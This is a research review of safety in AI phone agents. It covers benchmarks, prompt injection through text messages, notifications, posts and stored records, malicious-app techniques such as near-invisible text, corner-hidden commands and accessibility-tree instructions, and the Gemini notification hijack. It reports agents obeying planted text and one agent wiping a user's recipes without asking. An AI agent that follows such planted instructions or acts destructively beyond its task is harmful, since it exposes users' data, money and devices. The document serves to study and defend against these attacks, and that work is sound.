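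The injection tasks were harder still. In a typical one, the user asks the agent to check the latest text message, which comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to sell the user's shares. The agent passes if it refuses, asks for consent or just finishes the original task. GPT-4o passed 3 of the 50 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 15. Newer benchmarks, including GhostEI-Bench and *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), focus on such attacks, while MobileRisk and Phone-Harm, the latter from *CORA* (2026), are mainly used to test automatic checks.

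#### Newer models

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, ran more recent models on the same 250 tasks. They publish scores that combine safety and usefulness with different weights, and the underlying rates follow from their formulas:

| Model | Low-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92% | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 46% | 49% |
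| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 43% | 13% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the high-risk group here includes the injection tasks and the agents did not have to write down safety concerns first. Still, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever refused a low-risk task, so their caution no longer makes them much less useful. But they still completed more than a third of the tasks they should have stopped. The researchers ran both models in March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

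Yu and colleagues also reviewed the 150 high-risk tasks by hand. In 136 of them, the user's request looked harmless, and the danger came from what the agent would find on the phone. Screening requests before the agent starts could therefore catch only a small part of the risk.

### Safe choices and failures to act

GPT-5.1 neither completed nor refused about 14% of the high-risk tasks. It may have chosen a safe alternative, or it may have failed before it reached the dangerous step. A score for the whole task doesn't distinguish between these cases, which need different fixes.

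PhoneSafety, Tang and colleagues' benchmark of 700 risky moments, addresses this problem. People first carried out tasks on real Android phones, producing 4,512 recorded trajectories in more than 130 Chinese apps. The researchers then picked out moments when the next action decides whether something goes wrong. The model receives the user's request, the recent actions and the current screen, and it proposes one action, which is not executed.

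In one PhoneSafety case, the user wants to download a song, but the app requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. If the agent leaves the page or taps somewhere irrelevant, PhoneSafety counts this as a failure to act, not a safe choice, even though the agent spends no money.

The 700 moments include 221 where the agent should ask before proceeding, 195 where it should refuse a harmful instruction, and 170 where it should avoid doing more than the task requires. The rest involve deceptive screens (78) and unnecessary permissions (36).

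An invented example shows why failures to act need a category of their own:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Failed to act | Unsafe share of the cases where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Agent B | 85% | 15% | 0% | 15.0% |

Agent A does less harm overall, so a test that counted only harmful outcomes would rank it first. But it acted in only 60% of the cases, and it made the unsafe choice in a sixth of those. If its developers improved its screen reading so that it acted in every case, and it still made the unsafe choice a sixth of the time, it would be unsafe in 16.7% of all cases, more often than agent B.

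The real results contain a similar case. The table covers the 684 moments that a program could score reliably.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Failed to act | Safe share of the cases where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
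| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It appeared harmless in 90.5% of cases, mostly because it did nothing relevant. When it took relevant action, it was unsafe a third of the time, compared with a seventh for Gemini.

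Skill and judgement were largely separate. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on ordinary phone tasks (52.8% and 53.0%). When they acted at risky moments, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. Across all eight models, ordinary skill correlated strongly with the ability to act at all (0.91) and weakly with choosing safely (0.24). Eight models are too few for the exact correlations to be reliable, but the gap between Claude and MobileAgent would be hard to explain if skill and judgement were closely linked.

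The researchers also tested five models without screenshots on a subset of 200 cases. Failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Counting only harmful actions would make the agents seem much safer, even though the count fell because they could no longer see the screen.

The weaker models failed mostly on harmful instructions. GELab-Zero 4B, MobileAgent 3.5 and MAI-UI 8B complied with 67% to 70% of them, so they need better judgement. The strongest models had more trouble when they needed to avoid doing too much. Gemini, Claude and Seed made the safe choice in only about a third of these cases and failed to act in more than half. Better screen reading would probably help in these cases.

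PhoneSafety's scoring has weaknesses. The safe share compares models on different cases, because each model acts in a different set of moments and a weak model may act only in the easy ones. The scoring program compares each proposed action with only one safe and one unsafe reference action, so it can count a sensible alternative as a failure. Giving models credit for asking the user, a common alternative, raised their safe rates by up to 4.8 points but did not change their ranking.

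The rule about when an agent needs permission matters more. Under the main test's strict rule, the agent must ask whenever it might need further authorisation. Under a looser rule, it may go ahead if the request already authorises the action. When the researchers rescored Gemini's unchanged answers under the looser rule, its unsafe rate rose from 7.5% to 34.0%, apparently because needless questions now counted against it. When the researchers translated the instructions into English but left the screens in Chinese, the unsafe rates of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 also more than doubled, to between 17.5% and 20.5%.

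### Emulators and real phones

An emulator is cheap to run, and nobody loses money if the agent makes a mistake in a mock banking app. Researchers can reset the emulator to the same state before every attempt and read an app's database to check whether the agent really sent a message.

Emulators and mock apps make these tests less realistic. Commercial apps change constantly, depend on live accounts and other users, and may not run in an emulator at all. MobileSafetyBench includes a routine that closes random advertisements in the stock-trading app so they don't disrupt the test. This makes the results easier to reproduce but removes a common source of wrong taps. On the other hand, a mock bank lacks a real bank's fraud checks, so some of the harmful runs might have failed in practice.

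Tests on real phones have the opposite problem. Sun and colleagues had to restore the phone and apps by hand after every run, so they tried only 50 of their tasks that way. For a larger test of 144 tasks, they used recordings from real phones and checked the agent's choices step by step. PhoneSafety also uses recordings. Recordings show real apps, but the agent never sees the consequences of its own actions, so it cannot notice a mistake and recover.

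Li and colleagues argue that artificial tests make agents look safer than they are. They cite one benchmark in which agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, and another that only simulated the tools, in which the failure rate was 23.9%. But the two benchmarks also used different tasks and models, so realism may explain only part of the difference. Of the 40 benchmarks in the review, 34 used simplified test environments and only one used live systems.

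### People, programs and AI models as judges

MobileSafetyBench and PhoneSafety use fixed rules to decide whether a run was safe. These rules produce the same verdict every time but cover only the outcomes their designers thought of. Human judges are more flexible, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Two experts who independently labelled 158 typical PhoneSafety answers agreed on 86.1% of them.

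Many researchers therefore use an AI model as the judge. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of desktop agents, reports that GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 97.6% of 250 cases. Agreement was lowest for illegal content, at 92%. GPT-4o did much worse on R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise risks in records of agents' actions. Li and colleagues report that its accuracy on that test was 74.4%. An AI judge's reliability evidently depends on how clear-cut the cases are, and subtle side effects are probably among the harder ones.

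AI judges also have known biases. According to Li and colleagues, they change their verdict in about 40% of cases when the order of the answers changes, inflate scores for longer answers by about 15%, and favour their own output by 5% to 7%. A benchmark can reduce judges' bias towards their own output by using several models as judges and excluding any that it is testing.

### How far benchmarks agree

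Li and colleagues compared how four safety benchmarks ranked 12 models and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure a single underlying quality. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10. None of the benchmarks was designed for phones. AgentHarm consists of harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target.

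Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because AgentHarm tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, while AgentDojo tests whether it ignores planted instructions, and a model can be good at one but not the other. GPT-5.4 scored only 4% for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, but attacks against it succeeded every time on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 scored 74% on AgentHarm but had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%.

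The gap between the two injection benchmarks is more worrying, because both are meant to test the same weakness. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 100% of cases on AgentDojo and in none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the 100% rate reflects a real vulnerability, because the models' ranking was similar in most of AgentDojo's settings. But a scoring fault could produce the same pattern, and such a wide gap suggests that the test set-up mattered at least as much as the models.

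Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also vary widely across phone benchmarks. It took the unsafe action in 7.8% of PhoneSafety's harmful-instruction cases and completed 46% of MobileSafetyBench's high-risk tasks. On real phones, it completed 86% of the tasks that Sun and colleagues set. The tests differ in what they count as harmful, how strict the prompt's safety instructions are, and whether the agent makes one decision or several. A buyer who saw only one of these results could misjudge how careful the model is.

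Most benchmarks also don't penalize excessive caution. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. They classed only MobileSafetyBench as testing specifically for needless refusals. They also found that nobody had checked benchmark results against records of real incidents, so it isn't known how well the scores predict harm to users.

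## Instructions hidden in messages, notifications and pop-ups

Someone had to install the malicious apps that Wu and colleagues built before they could steal data, but other attackers don't need to put anything on the phone. They write instructions into a message, a post or a product name, and the attack begins when an agent reads and follows them. Most of the agents researchers have tested this way often followed the planted text, and in 2025 a security researcher showed that ordinary messages could steer Gemini on Android.

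### Why an agent mistakes content for instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the text on the screen in one input. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page. But the model learns this preference from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it, so there is no guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the on-screen text. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's entry separately, and the database will then never run the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

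Screenshots make it even harder for an agent to tell the app's own buttons from a stranger's words, because both appear in the same picture. The accessibility tree doesn't reliably show who wrote the text either. In *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) suggest that operating systems should let app developers mark where each element comes from. An agent could then trust a warning from Android more than a sentence in a product title.

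An agent can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because some are part of the task. An app may require it to choose a delivery time before paying, for example. Users also sometimes want the agent to follow another person's message, as when someone asks it to buy whatever their flatmate has requested in a chat. A stranger's message in the same app looks much the same, and only the context shows that the user didn't want the agent to act on it.

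### What a stranger can put on a phone

Attackers can reach an agent more easily through a phone than through a website. Anyone who knows the phone's number can send a text message, which may appear over whatever app the agent is using, whereas an agent sees instructions planted on a website only if it visits the site. *MobileWorldSafety* points out that hostile text in a calendar invitation or an email attachment can also remain among the user's own records, where an agent tends to take it as fact.

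*MobileProbe* (2026), a security test from November, gives a typical description of this attacker's powers. The attacker develops an ordinary app or publishes content, but has no special access to the phone and can't see inside the agent or change the user's request.

An attacker who hides instructions in a message usually doesn't know when the agent is running or what the user has asked it to do, so they have to guess which task will lead the agent to read the message. The user might also notice the strange message first. But messages cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker can send the same one to thousands of people.

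Benchmarks remove most of this uncertainty because researchers write each planted text for a particular task and put it where the agent will probably see it. The resulting rates measure how often an agent gives in to a well-aimed attack, but not how often that happens to users.

### Planted text in ordinary apps

Liu and colleagues studied how agents handle hostile content in real apps. Almost everything in such apps is harmless, and feeds change too often for a repeatable test, so the researchers planted the hostile text themselves. Their software intercepts what the phone sends to the agent and rewrites text in places where other people can normally write, such as a post, a product title or a file name. It makes the same change in the screenshot and in the accessibility tree. The planted texts averaged about ten tokens (words or parts of words).

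In the live test, six agents attempted 122 tasks in 12 Android apps. Each attack was designed to make the agent either tap the planted element or give up the task early. The agents made the intended error in 42.0% of runs on average, and the share of tasks they completed fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. Five of the six were research agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-R1, and they made the error in 32% to 59% of runs. The sixth, the commercial agent UI-TARS-1.5, made it in only 8.8%. Liu and colleagues think its special training in operating screens may explain the lower rate, but they did not test this separately.

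Agents sometimes respond to planted text with harmful actions that the text did not suggest. In one run, the user wanted to delete certain recipes from a recipe app, and the planted text claimed that this was impossible. The agent concluded that the app was broken. Although the text had not mentioned Android's settings, the agent opened them and cleared the app's data without asking, which deleted every recipe the user had saved. Liu and colleagues chose this run because it was extreme. Most successful attacks ended with a wrong tap, which may do no damage, or an early stop.

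The team also tested models on more than 3,000 scenarios from 33 commercial apps. In each scenario, the model saw one screen and chose one action. The average error rate was 36.1%, and newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-4o made the intended error 53.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5 and 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Neither test shows whether the attack would have harmed the user. *MobileWorldSafety*, a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, checks whether harm occurred, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address. It has 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps, including email, calendar, maps, shopping and the social network Mastodon. Some tasks also use one of five tool servers, programs that return data to the agent directly instead of through a screen. The user's request is always harmless, and the standard test doesn't warn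 the model about planted text.

The attacks arrive in five ways:

- **Direct messages**, such as a text message or an email.
- **Web content**, including product pages.
- **Community posts**, in a social network or a work chat.
- **Stored records**, such as an invoice or a calendar entry.
- **Tool responses**, in the data that a tool server returns.

When a run ends, a program checks the phone's state. If the agent has completed neither the attack nor the user's task, an AI model reads the record of the run and decides what happened. A human expert agreed with the model in 70 of 76 such cases. An attack counts as successful if the agent carried it out or took at least one concrete step towards it. Runs in which the agent never reached the planted text don't count.

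| Model | Runs that reached the planted text (of 142) | Attack success rate | Resisted and finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

All four general-purpose models did what the attacker wanted more often than they safely finished the user's task. The two models at the bottom, which specialise in operating screens, had lower attack success rates but also got stuck more often before reaching the planted text. *MobileWorldSafety* attributes much of their apparent safety to their getting stuck. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the attack success rate already excludes those runs. Getting stuck could still lower the rate indirectly if the attacks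 these models did reach happened to be the weaker ones.

Planted text worked least often in tool responses, probably because their fixed format separates data from instructions more clearly. It worked well in direct messages against all the general-purpose models. The researchers suspect that a message addressed to the user carries some implied authority, so an agent tends to treat it as something it needs to handle.

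Agents were most easily led to disclose sensitive information, write false content, or delete or change things the user needed, all of which resemble normal office work. Most models were less likely to reveal the user's location or spread scam links, and only Gemini 3 Pro was especially prone to causing financial loss.

An agent may also be more likely to follow planted text when it is already struggling with its task. Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the 142 tasks without attacks. With attacks, it completed only 58 while also resisting the attack. But according to the researchers, most of the diverted runs would have failed anyway. They think a clear, simple instruction gives a stuck agent an easy next step. The drop may also overstate the lost work, since the 58 excludes runs in which the agent both finished the task and carried out the attack.

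### Pop-ups and messages that interrupt a task

An agent has to open an app to find a planted post, but a notification can appear in the middle of any task. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested such interruptions on Android emulators with 14 apps. In 75 of its 110 cases, a deceptive overlay or text-message notification appears while the agent is working. The researchers set each interruption to follow an action by the agent, such as opening a certain app, so that it arrived at the worst moment. An overlay might appear, for example, just as the agent was about to enter sensitive data. Some interruptions led to a fake website that the researchers had built.

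In 24 of the other 35 cases, the user asks for something harmful, and in the remaining 11 the phone already contains sensitive information that the agent might mishandle. The overall results therefore don't measure injection alone, but Chen and colleagues report that the interruptions succeeded more often than the other two kinds of test.

An AI model judged each run from the agent's actions and observations. The main score, called the vulnerability rate, is the share of cases in which the agent did all or part of what the attacker wanted. It leaves out cases where the agent failed at the task for reasons other than being deceived.

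| Model | Completed the task | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest | 45.5% | 41.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | 55.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 26.4% | 56.3% |

GPT-5 was the most capable model and the hardest to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble locating elements on the screen in this test, so its result is probably a weaker measure of its judgement. Fraud and disinformation attacks had the highest success rates, above 45% for several agents.

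In the benchmark, a helper app draws the overlays, and a real attacker would normally need an app installed on the phone to do the same. Liu and colleagues therefore consider pop-up attacks by outsiders largely impractical on phones. The fake text messages are more realistic, since a sender needs only the phone number. The benchmark's vulnerability rate combines results from the overlays and the text messages.

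Some of the agents' errors may also have little to do with deception. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and Bin, 2026) interrupted agents with ordinary permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts, and the agents' performance dropped substantially. An agent that makes mistakes after a harmless battery warning would probably struggle with a fake one too, even if it didn't believe it.

### Whether better agents resist better

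GPT-5's result suggests that stronger models may be less vulnerable to these attacks, but *MobileWorldSafety* suggests the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro reached the planted text more often than any other model tested there and, once it had, followed it most often. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a lower attack success rate of 57.9%. A capable agent can carry out more of an attack, so skill at operating a phone also helps the attacker unless the model learns whose instructions to follow.

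More reasoning before each action didn't reliably reduce attack success. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 57.9% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 51.2% with it off. The extra cases were mostly partial attacks. The model tended to stall without reasoning, but with reasoning it more often tried to fit the planted instruction into its task. Chen and colleagues found a similar increase for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and no change for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences of five to seven points on around a hundred cases could easily be due to chance, but the attack success rate didn't fall in any of the three comparisons.

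More elaborate software around the model did not consistently make agents safer. Attacks on Qwen3.5 succeeded 51.6% of the time in a simple agent and 52.3% of the time in one with separate components for planning, acting, checking and taking notes. When Chen and colleagues ran two of their models in two different agents, Qwen2.5-VL was safer in the more elaborate one, while GPT-4o was slightly safer in the simpler one.

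Whether the agent receives a screenshot may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' single-screen test, GPT-4o made the intended error 47.6% of the time when it received only the list of screen elements and 63.2% when it also received the screenshot. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 11.5% to 24.5%. The researchers conclude that images make agents more vulnerable, perhaps because apps use striking visuals to attract attention and planted text can do the same. But for Claude Sonnet 4, adding the screenshot made almost no difference (11.2% and 11.3%).

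### What the defences achieved

The simplest defence is to warn the model in the system prompt not to trust content from apps. Researchers have also tried scanning for injected instructions, making the agent review its own actions (reflection), and training the model on examples of attacks.

| Defence | Model | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 37.0% |
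| Warning | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 41.5% |
| Warning, scanner and check before each action | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 35.7% |
| Reflection | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 48.8% |
| Reflection | GPT-5-chat-latest | 41.7% | 34.6% |
| Training on attacks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 30.6% |

The first three rows come from *MobileWorldSafety*, the next two from Chen and colleagues, and the last from Liu and colleagues. The tests differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

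The warning helped mainly by making the agent stop. With the warning, the number of runs in which Qwen3.5 resisted the attack but left the task undone rose from 2 to 20, while the number in which it resisted and finished the task rose only from 58 to 60. Stopping is better than sending a contract to a stranger, but a user whose agent often gives up may switch the warning off or go back to doing the task by hand.

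General principles in the system prompt did almost nothing to protect agents against Wu and colleagues' malicious apps. One likely reason is that those apps blocked the task until the agent complied, whereas an agent that reads a planted message can usually ignore it and continue its task.

Adding a scanner and a check before each action lowered Qwen3.5's rate by only another 1.3 points. The scanner worked well on crude attacks with open commands to disregard the model's instructions, but it often missed text that fitted the task. For example, a request in an invoice to send confirmation to a certain address is not suspicious in itself, so the agent has to know whether the user deals with that address. With the stricter checks, the agent also safely finished slightly fewer tasks, 57 instead of 60.

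Training had the largest effect, but on a model that did poorly to begin with. Liu and colleagues first trained a small model on ordinary phone tasks. It became much better at them, but it also fell for planted text more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 61.5%. A second version, also trained on screens with planted text, fell for it 30.6% of the time and did about as well as the first on ordinary screens. But it chose the right action on only 24.5% of screens with planted text, compared with 43.0% of clean ones. Most of the test screens were ones that stronger models had got wrong, so these figures are worse than they would be on typical screens.

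On 18 tasks, attacks that planted the same text three or five times on a screen succeeded slightly less often than attacks that planted it once. Attacks that combined texts aimed at different errors succeeded in 83.3% of runs, compared with 50.0% for a single text. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but a defence that stops one planted text per screen may not stop several.

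### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The three studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined to conclude that planted text works about four times in ten. UI-TARS-1.5 made the intended error in 8.8% of Liu and colleagues' live runs, while Chen and colleagues report a vulnerability rate of 47.0% for the model's seven-billion-parameter version.

The studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues count a single tap on the planted element, even if the agent recovers and finishes the task. *MobileWorldSafety* requires harm on the phone, or at least a step towards it. Chen and colleagues use an AI judge throughout and include cases in which the harmful request came from the user.

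The studies also calculate their rates over different sets of runs. Liu and colleagues count every attacked run. *MobileWorldSafety* leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. Chen and colleagues leave out all runs in which the agent failed at the task without being deceived, even if it saw the attack and ignored it.

The runs of Qwen3.5 with a warning show how much this matters. Of 142 runs, 47 were successful attacks, 60 ended with the task safely finished, 20 stalled after the agent had seen the planted text, and 15 never got that far:

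| Runs counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attacked runs | 47 / 142 | 33.1% |
| Runs that reached the planted text | 47 / 127 | 37.0% |
| Only successful attacks and safely finished tasks | 47 / 107 | 43.9% |

The same behaviour thus gives a rate anywhere from 33% to 44%, depending on how stalled runs are counted. The counting method can also change how useful a defence appears. The warning lowered Qwen3.5's rate by 14.6 points if stalled runs count as resistance, but by only 8.5 points, from 52.5% to 43.9%, if they are excluded.

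The studies are harder to compare because *MobileWorldSafety* has no model in common with the other two. Most of the models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since released much stronger ones, which may resist injection better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. But newer models won't necessarily be more resistant, since the two injection benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared gave conflicting results even on newer models. Still, the low pass rates on MobileSafetyBench's 50 injection tasks, which come from yet another set of models and rules, also suggest that the weakness is common.

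### The Gemini notification case

Planted instructions have also worked against Gemini, which people use every day. On Android, Gemini can read out and answer notifications from other apps through a feature called Utilities. Security researcher Or Yair of SafeBreach found that text in a notification could influence what Gemini did next. The message could come from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger or plain SMS, and the victim didn't need to install anything. SafeBreach published the findings in *Gemini's Secret Affair* on 3 June 2026, more than six months after Google had fixed the problem.

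The mildest consequence was that an attacker could change what Gemini told the user. For example, an attacker who knew the name of the user's manager could make Gemini announce a message the manager had never sent. Without knowing any names, an attacker could still make Gemini attribute a false message to someone who really had written to the user, but couldn't choose which person. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* notes that the danger was greatest when people used the assistant hands-free, such as while driving. A driver who hears a familiar assistant read out a message from a familiar person has little reason to doubt it and can't safely check the screen.

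Google had already strengthened Gemini's defences after earlier SafeBreach research, which used calendar invitations to control the assistant. These defences were supposed to stop planted text from setting off actions in other apps and devices. Yair found a way to evade them, and in demonstrations Gemini then:

- opened connected windows in the victim's home, which showed that an attacker could also reach devices such as lights and a boiler
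- started the Zoom app and joined a meeting with the victim's camera on
- stored a false name for the user in its long-term memory
- set up a recurring task to read the user's recent messages every evening

The false memory and the recurring task could outlast the conversation. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so one message to a phone could also affect what the assistant did on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach had not managed to make such lasting changes in the calendar research.

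The researchers demonstrated these attacks under prepared conditions. In the Zoom test, for instance, they had set up the phone to connect to their own server. SafeBreach doesn't give a success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the attacks would have worked on strangers. The Hacker News and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* both report no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. That is reassuring but doesn't prove there were no victims, because a false spoken message might leave the user with nothing to report.

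SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifiers had dealt with the attacks. These separate models look for malicious instructions in material such as emails and files, and remove any they find before Gemini answers. Google made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to update an app.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) already describes the classifiers as one of several layers that the company was introducing. Google also trains Gemini on examples of attacks and surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Other layers remove suspicious links and request confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content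 & prompt injection*, when the system detects an attack, Gemini warns the user and may refuse to answer or leave out the suspicious part.

A classifier can learn to recognise known attacks without making the assistant itself any better at telling a message from a command. SafeBreach argues that existing defences will remain inadequate as long as one model receives both messages and commands, because an attacker's text only has to look legitimate enough. The company sells security testing and has a commercial interest in such warnings. Still, the scanner in *MobileWorldSafety* had this weakness. It caught blatant commands but missed text that suited the situation. Google's own classifier draws on a large collection of real attacks and may well do better, but Google has not published figures showing how much better.

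Users who don't want to depend on the classifiers can stop Gemini from reading notifications. They can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's Connected Apps settings, or withdraw the Google app's permission to read, answer and control notifications. The Hacker News describes this as the only control users have over this route. It also stops Gemini from reading messages aloud to someone who is driving.

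## Malicious apps on the same phone

A malicious app on the same phone can attack an agent in more ways than a stranger who can only send it messages. The app can also draw over other apps, intercept links meant for them, or alter the agent's screenshots. It may need few permissions of its own, because the agent already has the ones the attacker wants.

### Borrowing the agent's rights

*Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) traces the confused deputy problem to Norm Hardy, who described it in 1988, and dates its application to Android permissions to 2011. In the usual Android case, one app has a permission and carelessly uses it on behalf of any app that asks. For example, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an app that has no location permission but gets the phone's location through the system's settings app.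 The developer of the careless app can fix this by checking which app is asking.

That permission check doesn't work for a phone agent. A torch app that isn't allowed to read messages can change what appears on the screen, and the agent, which treats the screen as accurate, then opens the messages itself. The app never sends the agent a request that anyone could refuse.

Wu, Peng and colleagues built malicious apps that obtained data when the user sent the agent to those apps. Many of the attacks below work while the agent is using a different, benign app.

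*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) tested nine agents against 11 kinds of attack, most of which need a malicious app. Five were research agents (AutoDroid, Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, AppAgent and DroidBot-GPT) and four were anonymized commercial products. Each agent was vulnerable to between four and eight of the attacks, with an average of 6.3.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. At least six of the attacks worked on each agent. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested the agents MobileRun and Mobile-Use on physical phones.

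| Weakness | What the malicious app needs | Agents affected | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invisible window catches the agent's tap | Permission to draw over other apps | 7 of 9 | *From Assistants to Adversaries* |
| A pop-up appears just before the tap | The ability to show a pop-up | 7 of 9 | *From Assistants to Adversaries* |
| The agent opens a link that an impostor can answer | Nothing beyond being installed | 4 of 9 | *From Assistants to Adversaries* |
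| The agent reads text too faint for people to see | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The agent reads text behind the display's rounded corners | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Screenshots pass through shared storage | Access to shared storage | 4 of 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The agent broadcasts the text it types | Nothing beyond being installed | 3 of 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
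| A fake login screen covers the real one | An accessibility service | 5 of 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The agent reads text that exists only in the accessibility tree | Nothing, but the agent must open the app | 2 of 2 | Deivasigamani and colleagues |

### What the agent sees and the user doesn't

A user watching an agent work can't catch an attack that is invisible on the screen. People generally can't see text drawn at less than about 5% opacity, but a model receives the exact value of every pixel. Zhang and colleagues drew a sentence at 2% opacity and showed it to six models 20 times each. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, while Qwen3-VL-Plus read it 19 times and the small AutoGLM-Phone 18 times.

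The sentence was "This is a line of text", so the test shows that models can read such text but not how often they would obey instructions delivered this way. An attacker would still have to write an instruction that the model follows, as with any prompt injection.

An app can also hide commands in parts of the screen that the user can't see. Modern displays have rounded corners and a cut-out for the camera, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes anything an app draws in the missing areas. All five agents recognised a short command placed there. An agent could blank out the corners before passing the image to the model, but Zhang and colleagues consider this a workaround because the mismatch is in the hardware.

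An attacker can prepare this kind of content long before anyone uses an agent. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built misleading text into apps and left it unchanged while the agents ran. With their method, the app needs no information about the user's request and doesn't have to detect that an agent is present. They tested five agent frameworks on 546 tasks in 13 apps and found that such text can redirect an agent's actions.

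The accessibility tree can differ from the display even more than a screenshot does, because each app supplies the descriptions of its own buttons and text. Deivasigamani and colleagues built an app that displayed harmless text and put an instruction in the tree, where a sighted user wouldn't see it. The user asked the agent to summarise what was visible. The hidden instruction was to open Android's settings, find the phone's build number (a harmless stand-in for data worth stealing) and include it in the answer.

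| Agent | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 19 of 20 runs | 13 of 20 runs |
| Mobile-Use | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |

The table counts only runs in which the agent delivered the number. Mobile-Use with Qwen started to carry out the instruction in four of its five runs but finished in two. The researchers tried eight other ways of planting instructions, mostly in ordinary content such as notes and calendar entries. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from 15.0% for Mobile-Use with Qwen to 82.2% for MobileRun with Gemma. The figures for individual attacks are rough because each rests on so few runs. Neither Qwen nor Gemma is among the strongest models available.

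Giving the agent a screenshot as well made little difference, even though the hidden instruction doesn't appear in the picture. MobileRun with Gemma fell for the hidden text in all ten runs with screenshots and in nine of ten without them. With Qwen, it did so in six runs with screenshots and seven without. The agent apparently didn't compare the two views when it had both.

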